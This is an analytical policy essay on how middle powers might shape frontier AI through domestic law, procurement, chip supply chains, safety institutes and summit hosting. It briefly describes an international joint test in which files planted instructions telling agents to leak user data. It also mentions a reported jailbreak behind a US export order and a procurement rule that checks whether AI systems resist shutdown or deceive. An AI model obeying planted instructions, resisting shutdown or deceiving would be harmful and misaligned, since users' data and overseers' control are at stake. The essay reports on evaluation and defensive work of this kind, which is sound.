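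On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax and threatened new tariffs. Two days later, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. But on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October Trump broke off the talks again.

Enforcement of the Canadian tax had seemed almost certain, because the tax was already law and the companies were about to pay, but the chance fell to zero within a weekend. A developer deciding whether to obey a middle power's AI law should therefore consider both whether the government will catch a violation and whether it will resist pressure from Washington. In the invented example, suppose that each state would enforce the rule with a chance of 0.8 if left alone, but that half of them give way under pressure. The chance of enforcement then falls to 0.4. Five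 states still create a large enough expected loss to make the developer comply, at $1.2 billion, but four do not, at $0.96 billion.

Korea made concessions earlier in the process. Korean legislators had proposed competition rules for the largest online platforms, which would have covered Google and Apple as well as Korean companies such as Naver. American officials and members of Congress objected that the rules would single out US firms. The ruling party held back the bill during the 2025 trade talks. In a joint statement that November, Korea promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in its digital rules, including those on platforms. Korean companies also disliked the bill, so American pressure was probably not the only reason for the delay.

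Korea's AI Basic Act nevertheless took effect two months after that promise. CCIA (2025), a lobby group for American technology companies, had objected to parts of the draft decree, including its transparency duties and its process for deciding which systems are high-impact. But the US government's guide to the Act advises exporters on how to comply and describes Korea as an attractive market. Washington may have tolerated the law because it costs American companies little.

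A middle power's rule is most likely to help people in other countries if it forces a developer to alter its model, but such a rule is also expensive to follow and therefore more likely to provoke retaliation. A rule about documents costs less to follow and is safer for the government, but it changes less.

The United States can also retaliate in ways that matter more to AI than ordinary tariffs. Brookings expects it might respond to a joint effort by middle powers with licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, or pressure through security alliances. It could also cut off access to American models. Five states that share a rule would be stronger if they agreed in advance how to respond to a US threat against any one of them.

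### Leicht's objection

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht opposes using national law to influence how American companies develop AI. He argues that this approach was always of limited use and is now doing harm. In his view, even if a government calls its law a condition for entering its market, the law in effect regulates development when the market is important enough.

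He gives the EU's code of practice some credit as a tool, but doubts the EU would enforce it once it became a real burden. A frontier developer could ask the US administration for help and use its own economic weight. He is also unsure how much the code adds to California's Senate Bill 53. He thinks regulating foreign companies through a domestic market works best when few politicians are watching, as with data protection, and that AI now gets too much attention for that.

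Leicht also sees two kinds of harm. American supporters of AI safety now have to answer the charge that they want to import European regulation, and middle powers use up leverage they need for trade and defence to secure a benefit that goes mostly to other countries. He would rather middle powers prepare for criminal uses of AI and for damage to their own economies.

Canada's retreat supports his doubt about enforcement, at least for a country that relies heavily on the American market. His point about California is weaker. A developer's report to Californian officials doesn't give Korea or France the right to question the developer or restrict its model, and CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any current American state law. The state laws are also at risk. In December 2025 a federal executive order created a task force to challenge them in court,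 and the White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers cumbersome. If that happened, foreign laws could become the main binding rules on American developers.

A middle power could pass a modest law that protects its own people and still has some effect on developers. The law could require the safety framework and risk assessment that a developer already prepares for California, and add a local contact, a deadline for reporting incidents, and a power to suspend dangerous services. Complying would add little cost, so a developer would have little reason to leave the market or ask the US government for help. American critics would also find it harder to attack a foreign law that resembled those of California and New York.

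This reply has a more limited aim, since such a law would not stop a dangerous training run in the United States. It also agrees with much of Leicht's advice. Schwab and colleagues point out that most middle powers already regulate how people and organisations use AI, which is close to what he recommends. Leicht is right about foreign laws meant to force large changes on American developers, but he is wrong if he counts a duty to report incidents to the affected country as one of those laws.

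### Setting conditions as a customer

A government can avoid some of this conflict by setting conditions on its own purchases. A developer that rejects the conditions can decline the contract and keep selling to everyone else. The US government can still complain, but it will find it harder to object to a ministry that asks for test results before buying a system.

Of the countries Schwab and colleagues describe, Japan has gone furthest in setting requirements for the AI its government buys. Under a 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the government complete check sheets on testing and compliance. Officials verify the system before putting it into service and again after a major model update. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether a system resists being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception.

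The compliance condition also applies to purchasing. Enforcement is nearly certain because the buyer can check compliance before it signs, but less profit is at stake. If government contracts in each of five countries are worth $100 million in profit to a developer, the five governments together could persuade it to spend up to $500 million on meeting a shared condition. That might pay for a good deal of outside testing, but not for the $1 billion change in the earlier example.

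Governments can weaken this method by mixing it with industrial policy. Leicht distinguishes purchasing rules that require evidence from rules that favour domestic suppliers, which he regards as a step towards protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no rules favouring domestic suppliers in their study. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, Korea and others open public contracts to one another's companies to build up alternatives to American and Chinese suppliers. This could strengthen their bargaining position later, but Washington would be more likely to treat it as discrimination than it would a request for test results.

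To promote AI, Korea has required public bodies since July 2026 to consider AI products and services first when they buy, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). This helps the industry but does not by itself make any product safer. Under the AI Basic Act, public bodies must also give priority to certified products when they use high-impact AI. Korea could build on this requirement by specifying which tests a foreign model must pass to be certified.

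Financial regulators can extend the same approach to private buyers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank that ignores this guidance risks its licence, although the guidance is not a statute. The developer then has to satisfy the bank, its customer, even though the regulator has no authority over the developer.

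Either kind of buyer may protect only itself. A developer could build a well-tested version for governments and banks and sell a less carefully tested one to everyone else. Buyers could prevent this by requiring test results for the version on public sale and asking the developer to tell them when it changes that version.

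## Using supply chains, and the risk of being cut off

A government may also be able to set conditions as a supplier. Developers train and run frontier models on AI accelerators, processors specialised for AI calculations. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them but depend on factories, machines and materials in Taiwan, Korea, the Netherlands and Japan.

### From silicon wafer to AI accelerator

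An accelerator starts as part of a polished silicon disc, often from Japan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) coats the disc with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a Dutch machine projects a circuit pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern and add material, and TSMC repeats these steps for dozens of layers. It then cuts out the processors and mounts them beside stacks of mostly Korean memory.

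| Product | What it does | Main suppliers | World share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor quickly | SK hynix and Samsung (Korea) | 50% and 33% |
| Contract chipmaking | Turns a company's design into chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Print the finest circuit patterns | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Photoresist | Records the pattern on the wafer | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others (Japan) | About 90% |
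| Coating and developing machines | Apply and process the photoresist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90% |
| Silicon wafers | Form the base of the chip | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | About half |

The memory figures are shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). TSMC's share is for the same quarter and comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers both simple and advanced chips, and TSMC's lead is larger in the most advanced chips. The Japanese shares are rough industry estimates.

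High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips with thousands of connections between them. A language model has to read its active parameters from memory for each short piece of text it produces. If those parameters take up 160 gigabytes and the memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, each read takes a fiftieth of a second. The model could then produce only about 50 pieces of text a second for a single conversation, however fast the processor calculates.

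TSMC would be the hardest of these companies to replace quickly. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that factories still could not meet demand for advanced AI processors. But rivals are catching up. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both began selling chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation before TSMC did. Taiwan also depends on American weapons, so its government is unlikely to threaten to stop shipments.

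### When a supplier can bargain

A large market share gives a government leverage only if buyers have few substitutes and replacing the supplier would take so long that they would rather agree than wait. The government must also be able to stop or delay exports, and its country must be able to bear the lost sales and any retaliation for longer than buyers can do without the product.

Korean high-bandwidth memory is hard to replace. The only other large producer is Micron, an American company with 18% of the market, and it could not supply the rest soon. LaPedus reports in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* that suppliers already appeared to have sold all their 2026 output in advance. A new memory factory also takes years to build and bring to full production.

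*Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that SK hynix told investors its rivals could not quickly copy its advantages in quality, output and customer trust. But Samsung's HBM share rose from 21% to 33% in one quarter, which shows how fast an established manufacturer can gain ground once customers accept its product. Korea loses nothing when Samsung takes share from SK hynix, because both companies are Korean, but it would lose if Micron, an American company, made a similar gain.

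The Korean government can require export licences for strategic goods, but it has little experience of using them against an ally and would have to defend doing so under its trade agreement with the United States.

The likely losses are the biggest obstacle. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, between 2026 and 2028. Samsung and SK hynix, the two Korean companies, take about 72% of the three companies' combined DRAM revenue, according to Counterpoint Research's figures. If their share of profits is the same, they would earn about $34 billion a month. Only part of this comes from American customers, but few Korean governments would risk even a fraction of it for a rule on AI testing. Korea also relies on American troops for its defence.

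Dutch lithography is even harder to replace, because no other company sells extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML spent about two decades developing them, with help from its customers and suppliers. The Dutch government also controls exports. It has kept these machines out of China since 2019 by not licensing their export, and since 2023 it has required licences for some older models too.

A Dutch ban on exporting new ASML machines would take time to hurt American developers, because existing factories would keep producing chips. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would work faster. But TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix are among ASML's largest customers, so the Netherlands would hurt other middle powers first. ASML's machines also need light sources made by its subsidiary in San Diego, and Washington could block their export in return.

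The Dutch reaction to a much smaller threat suggests that the country would accept little lost business. The Dutch government is fighting an American bill that would stop ASML from selling or servicing machines in China. The bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is roughly a quarter of ASML's 2025 sales.

A threat of a complete embargo by either country is therefore hard to believe. A promise to give some buyers priority is more plausible, particularly while memory is scarce. TechInsights notes that large buyers increasingly sign long-term supply agreements, and a government could support them in return for something it wants.

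### Japan's restrictions on Korea

In July 2019 Japan used a supply position of this kind by tightening controls on exports of three materials to Korea: photoresist for the most advanced chips, hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning wafers, and fluorinated polyimide film for flexible screens. Japanese exporters had been able to ship chip materials to Korea for up to three years under one licence. From 4 July they needed a separate licence for each contract to export the three materials, and approval could take about 90 days. In August Japan also removed Korea from its list of countries with simplified export procedures.

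Japan said that Korea's export controls were too weak. Korea saw Japan's measures as retaliation for its Supreme Court's 2018 rulings, which ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

Korea seemed very exposed. In the first five months of 2019, Japan supplied 92% of its imported photoresist, 94% of its imported fluorinated polyimide and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to Korea fell to zero in August, but Korean chip factories kept running. They used their stocks and found other suppliers, and Japan began approving some shipments within weeks.

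Japanese hydrogen fluoride was fairly easy to replace. The Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of the high-purity liquid, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in June 2020. By that year, Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan had fallen by more than four-fifths since 2018. The Korean government also committed 7.8 trillion won over seven years to research on materials, parts and equipment.

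Photoresist was harder to replace. Korean companies bought some from a Belgian plant part-owned by Japan's JSR, and the American company DuPont agreed to produce it in Korea. But Korea still imported most of its photoresist from Japan several years later. Japan therefore lost much of one market because of its threat, but largely kept its position in photoresist.

Japan lifted the special licensing rule in March 2023, after Korea's new president proposed that a Korean foundation pay the victims. The proposal gave Japan much of what it had wanted, but it came nearly four years after the restrictions began and followed an election in Korea rather than a shortage of materials, so it is weak evidence that the restrictions worked. There is much stronger evidence that they made Korea look for other suppliers. A Korean threat to cut off memory chips would likewise give the American government a strong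 reason to help Micron expand.

### American control over foreign machines

The United States can also restrict its allies' exports. A foreign-made product generally falls under US export controls if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, though the threshold is lower for some destinations and products. The "foreign direct product" rules also cover specified goods that a company makes directly with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment comes from such technology.

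Suppose a Dutch machine sells for $60 million and contains $9 million of controlled American parts. The parts make up 15% of the price, which is below the usual threshold. A foreign direct product rule could still cover the machine, because the rule does not depend on the American share of the price.

Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so these rules let Washington claim authority over much of what allied factories make. In December 2024 it used them to require licences for shipping advanced high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in Korea. Samsung and SK hynix had to comply or risk losing American tools and customers. Memory is Seoul's best source of leverage, but it shares control over exports to China with Washington.

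A similar rule for chipmaking equipment exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give both countries 150 days to match American controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they refused, the United States would apply its own restrictions to their equipment. The bill also covers maintenance of machines that ASML has already delivered to China.

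The Dutch government called the US bill to curb ASML's exports unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Reuters reporting relayed by a Chinese state newspaper (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech*). The Netherlands is right to involve the EU, because retaliating alone against the country that supplies ASML's light sources would be difficult.

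### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Countries that supply the hardware also depend on the United States for processors, cloud services and models. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could restrict the models.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for only a few days. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available to a small group of approved users. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

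The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor, already known software flaws. According to Nam's *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026), the news site Semafor instead attributed the directive to officials' fear that a China-linked group had gained access to the model.

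Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model. The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible, said such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments. Those departments do review ordinary licence applications.

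The legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

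The department could argue that a rival can "distil" a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. But its bureau had previously said that potential access to technology is not a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The legal doubts did not help users abroad, who had already lost access.

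On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but not to foreign ones. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and by the next day Anthropic had restored each model to its users worldwide. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. Anthropic also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

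The order cut off close partners abroad as well as potential enemies. The Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics had gained access to Mythos only that month, through a programme for finding software flaws. All three lost it, and Samsung's position as the world's second-largest maker of high-bandwidth memory did not protect it. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on Mistral's models.

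The economic damage was probably small. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, points out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and that most European businesses did not need the most capable models. He makes an exception for cyber defence, where a hospital or power company needs to find its weaknesses before attackers do. The harm would also be greater if Washington restricted several developers at once. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that within weeks Washington had pushed OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

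There is little sign that foreign protests ended the controls. Talks between Anthropic and the US government did more to end them. Shamir had predicted that Washington would back down because the order also barred foreign staff at American laboratories from doing their own work.

### What governments could do with their positions

Mark Carney responded to the suspension by saying that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Earlier in the year he had advocated a coalition of Canada, Britain, European countries, Korea and Japan. Bergen and Nussbaum write in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that the members would share computing resources and use their companies in the technology supply chain as leverage. At the extreme, this would mean threatening to withhold supplies. Korea and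 the Netherlands would then have to risk far more than Canada, which has no comparable position in chips.

Lim Jong-in, a security scholar at Korea University, proposed a friendlier exchange. He told Nam that Korea should use its strength in chip manufacturing to become a trusted partner with continued access to advanced models. This would protect Korean users but would not by itself give Korea any influence over safety rules. Seoul could also ask, for example, for advance notice of any restriction on models that Korean hospitals and banks use, and for reports of incidents that affect Korea, in return for backing long-term supplies of memory chips. Korea and the United States could add these terms to their cooperation under Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative.

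The Korean government could not secure such a bargain through memory contracts, because SK hynix sells mainly to chip designers such as Nvidia, which do not control how OpenAI tests its models. It would need a promise from Washington or from OpenAI itself.

The remaining approach is to depend less on American suppliers. Governments call this "sovereign AI", which Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. The paper recommends four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with the US or China, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries.

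Hedging offers the fastest protection. A government can keep an openly released model on computers it owns and run it if an American company cuts off access. The substitute may be weaker and will eventually need new processors, but a foreign government cannot make the developer shut it off. Hospitals and ministries would need to test the substitute in advance, since software built around one model may not work properly with another.

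Building shared capacity would take longer. Fortune (2026) reported a proposal for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Money is one obstacle. The EU has offered up to €10 billion in public funds for as many as seven large AI computing centres, while Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects this year. The new centres would also depend on foreign chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots, likewise plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

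Shamir suggests that Europe also host computing for American developers, who are short of it. In May, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. Hosting would give Europe something to bargain with, but it would not guarantee access, because the June order would have applied to Anthropic wherever its servers were.

Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their supply positions to apply pressure. In its view, an open threat would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid, and mutual dependence already gives both sides a reason for restraint. It suggests they instead make that dependence more visible and better organised, while building up stocks and alternative suppliers.

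The best reply is that dependence on foreign suppliers restrains Washington only if officials there expect a response. There is no sign that they considered Korean memory chips when they cut off Samsung in June, and their procedure did not require them to ask the State Department how allies might react. China has shown that a credible threat can work. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Three weeks later, the United States agreed to suspend for a year its rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended the new controls.

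Korea and the Netherlands cannot simply copy China because, unlike China, they rely on the United States for their defence. Brookings is right about public threats, but it expects too much of mutual dependence alone. Middle powers could agree privately on a proportionate response to another cut-off, such as moving American buyers down the queue for new equipment, and tell the US government in advance. A delay would cost exporters less than an embargo, so American officials would be more likely to believe the threat.

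Shamir wants middle powers to use their place in the supply chain, but gives no example of one that has obtained an AI safety rule this way. Japan's dispute with Korea was about history and trade, and the Dutch restrictions on ASML were meant to slow Chinese chipmaking. In the closest case, the US government obtained a promise of testing before release by controlling access to Anthropic's models, but it had legal authority over the developer, which no middle power has.

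## Using testing, science and the role of host

A government with no chip industry to bargain with may still have knowledge to offer. Most governments cannot evaluate new models themselves, so a state that tests models well can supply the methods, thresholds and evidence that others use.

Britain has the clearest success. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the country's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had fixed some of those weaknesses. The institute has no legal power over OpenAI, but it changed products used worldwide because it found faults that the company also wanted to fix.

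Britain had also hoped for wider effects when it founded the institute in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised that evidence on the risks would lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance".

### What an institute needs

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical bodies without regulatory powers. They mainly tested models, but also did research, helped to write standards and cooperated with institutes abroad.

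An institute needs people who can design a test and notice when it has gone wrong. It also needs access that ordinary customers don't have. A customer who asks a model for help with a cyberattack may get a refusal, which shows that the safeguard worked but not what the model could do without it. A tester who can switch the safeguards off before the model's release can measure both how well they work and what the model can do without them.

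Computing power is the third requirement. Suppose an institute gives a model 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and lets it use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. The model could use a billion tokens in total, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The institute would pay again for each new model or change in the set-up. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheaper tests can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

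| Institute | Money | Technical staff | Legal position | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million a year | More than 100 | Part of a ministry; cannot compel developers | Tests unreleased models by agreement |
| Korea | A share of the 27.4 billion won planned for AI safety and trust in 2027 | 6 evaluators | The AI Basic Act provides for it, but only the ministry can issue orders | By agreement |
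| Canada | C$50 million over five years | No comparable figure | Part of a ministry; cannot compel developers | By agreement |
| Japan | More than Korea's institute has | Growing | Part of a government technology agency; cannot compel developers | By agreement; memorandum with Anthropic since October 2025 |
| Singapore | About $37 million in 2022 to set up the centre that became the institute | No comparable figure | Based at a university; cannot compel developers | By agreement |

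The British figures come from UK AISI, which also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The Canadian and Singaporean budgets come from a 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues, so they may be out of date.

Korea's six AI safety evaluators became a political issue in September 2026, when a ruling-party lawmaker published the number (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) gives 200 for Britain and 34 for the United States. The British number may include people who do other work, but even the British institute's own figure of 100 is more than sixteen times Korea's.

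The following week another lawmaker compared Korea's 2027 spending plans for AI development and AI safety. The government planned to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times its safety budget, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026) puts the safety budget at 27.4 billion won, about $18 million, and reports that the science ministry promised new safety measures in December. Korea could multiply its testing staff several times over for a tiny fraction of its infrastructure budget, but finding the people would take longer than funding them because AI companies are hiring them too.

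### A joint test in nine languages

Small institutes can share the work through an international network. The Australian government says the network is based on a statement of intent on safety science that governments issued at the Seoul AI summit on 21 May 2024. The network began work that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

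In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change as a turn towards rigorous and comparable measurement. The new name also suited the US government, which had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier.

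The network has run at least three joint tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents, or models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on hacking. The American institute did not take part.

For the first part, the institutes compiled about 160 tasks in English, mostly from public test sets. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained a planted instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. An agent might also have to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password. The tools were simulated, so no real data or money moved.

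The institutes translated the tasks into eight more languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu, for a total of roughly 1,500 tasks. They then tested two unnamed models as agents on these tasks. Human reviewers and two other models graded each agent's reasoning and actions as well as its final answer.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly more than in other languages overall, though the ranking of languages varied by type of task. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise, which tested conversations instead of agents, the highest pass rates reached about 99%.

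An agent could fail without causing harm, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools, so these figures do not mean that the agents caused harm in 60% of cases. With only 160 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points, and small gaps between languages may be due to chance.

The result about the graders is probably more useful to other testers. The two judging models disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, and they were too lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on a model to grade its Korean results would miss some unsafe behaviour and would need Korean speakers to find out how much.

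This let members without much computing power contribute. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. Korea checked the English grading, translated and graded the Korean tasks, and varied the test settings to see what changed.

In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the transcripts. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. But the two models were openly released and often gave up or wasted the extra tokens, and the institutes warned that stronger models might behave differently. Britain's July 2026 warning about cheap tests suggests the institutes were right to be careful. As models improve, a thorough test may cost more than most members can pay, and the members that can afford it will set the methods.

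### Whose methods the network adopts

The network (NAAIMES) published its first guidance, *Best Practice*, when it met in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* tells independent testers how to choose a test, get a model's best performance and record the results. It relies most on a draft by the US standards agency, NIST, including for its three principles of test design: comparability, realism and control of costs.

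In February, NIST (2026) said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the American institute's own efforts, and that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The finished guidance supports the claim of American influence, though an agency has reason to exaggerate its influence. As in Lall's account of the Basel Committee, the participant that arrived with a detailed draft got much of it into the final text.

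Other members contributed less, but their work appears in the guidance and related papers. The guidance recommends Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as testing software, refers testers to a Singaporean starter kit, and cites the EU's code of practice on what makes a test valid. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute published an accompanying paper on what testers should disclose. That paper favours openness about methods but recommends withholding material that could help someone build a weapon or get round a safeguard. The French institute's paper advises testers with little money to start by asking which decision a result could change.

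The guidance is voluntary and fairly narrow. It covers tests graded by software, and leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Members plan to work on agents next. Korea, Canada and Singapore have all handled transcripts from the joint test, so they could draft part of the guidance on agents before the Americans do.

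A method has more influence once a recognised standards body adopts it. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that the institutes are well placed to contribute technical work to these bodies because they combine expertise with public authority. She also notes that ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years. The network could therefore publish guidance quickly, and national bodies could submit the parts that prove sound to the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

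Korea has good contacts for standards work. Its standards agency hosted a summit in December 2025 that drew more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). At the summit, ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency issued the Seoul Statement on using standards to advance AI. The statement is only a general commitment, and a technical proposal from Korea would be better evidence of its influence.

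Singapore is trying a different route with a programme, announced in May 2026, to accredit independent companies that test AI. It is the first in Asia, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. If banks elsewhere in Asia begin asking for an accredited tester, Singapore's idea of a good test will spread without negotiation between governments.

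### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also need someone to review the research. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, they asked for a scientific report on advanced AI and chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but independent experts write the text, and the British institute has supplied the secretariat. The report describes risks and possible responses without recommending a policy.

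The 2026 edition found that testing was falling behind the models, according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. The edition estimated that AI agents could complete programming tasks that would take a person about 30 minutes, up from under 10 minutes a year before. By the end of the year, newer models could complete much longer tasks. An annual report can establish what the evidence was, but a regulator deciding about next month's model needs more recent evidence.

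The International AI Safety Report's influence on law is easiest to trace in California. The experts who advised the governor on frontier AI used its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Their own report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed that September, contains all three. American companies, campaigners and legislators had been arguing about these measures for some time, so the international report probably contributed vocabulary and some authority more than the law's content.

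The report's connection with the EU's code of practice is more personal, because Bengio oversaw the report while chairing the group that drafted the code's measures for reducing severe risks. A government that supports such a prominent scientist may gain influence indirectly, but it cannot direct him. Bengio is Canadian, but Canada can claim less credit for the report than that suggests, because Britain commissioned it and ran the secretariat.

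### What Korea did as host of the G20

A host decides which subjects get time and who drafts the first text. In 2010 Korea became the first country outside the G7 to host a G20 leaders' summit, and it used the year to add help for poor countries and a stronger safety net for financial crises to the agenda.

The second came from Korea's experience. In late 2008 foreign banks stopped renewing dollar loans to Korean banks, and the US Federal Reserve agreed to swap up to $30 billion for Korean won. That arrangement expired in February 2010. Korea wanted countries with sound policies to be assured of such help before a crisis began.

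In August 2010 the International Monetary Fund removed the informal ceiling on its credit line for countries with strong economies and allowed them to hold it for longer. It also created a precautionary credit line for countries that did not quite qualify for the first. The G20 leaders endorsed both changes in Seoul in November. Korea's more ambitious proposal, a permanent system of currency swaps between central banks, failed because it would have required the Federal Reserve and others to commit in advance to providing currency.

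The Fund had its own reasons to make its loans more attractive, so Korea was only partly responsible for the change. The practical result was also modest, as only Macedonia used the new line before the Fund replaced it in 2011, and Korea never applied for either.

Korea's work on development lasted longer. The G20 had spent its first summits on rescuing banks and reviving growth. Many developing countries wanted development on the agenda, and Korea made it a main item. The leaders adopted the Seoul Development Consensus, with an action plan covering nine subjects, including infrastructure and food security. Korea and South Africa chaired a new working group, which continued under later presidencies. This is good evidence that a host can set an agenda, but much weaker evidence that it can make the largest members pay for what follows.

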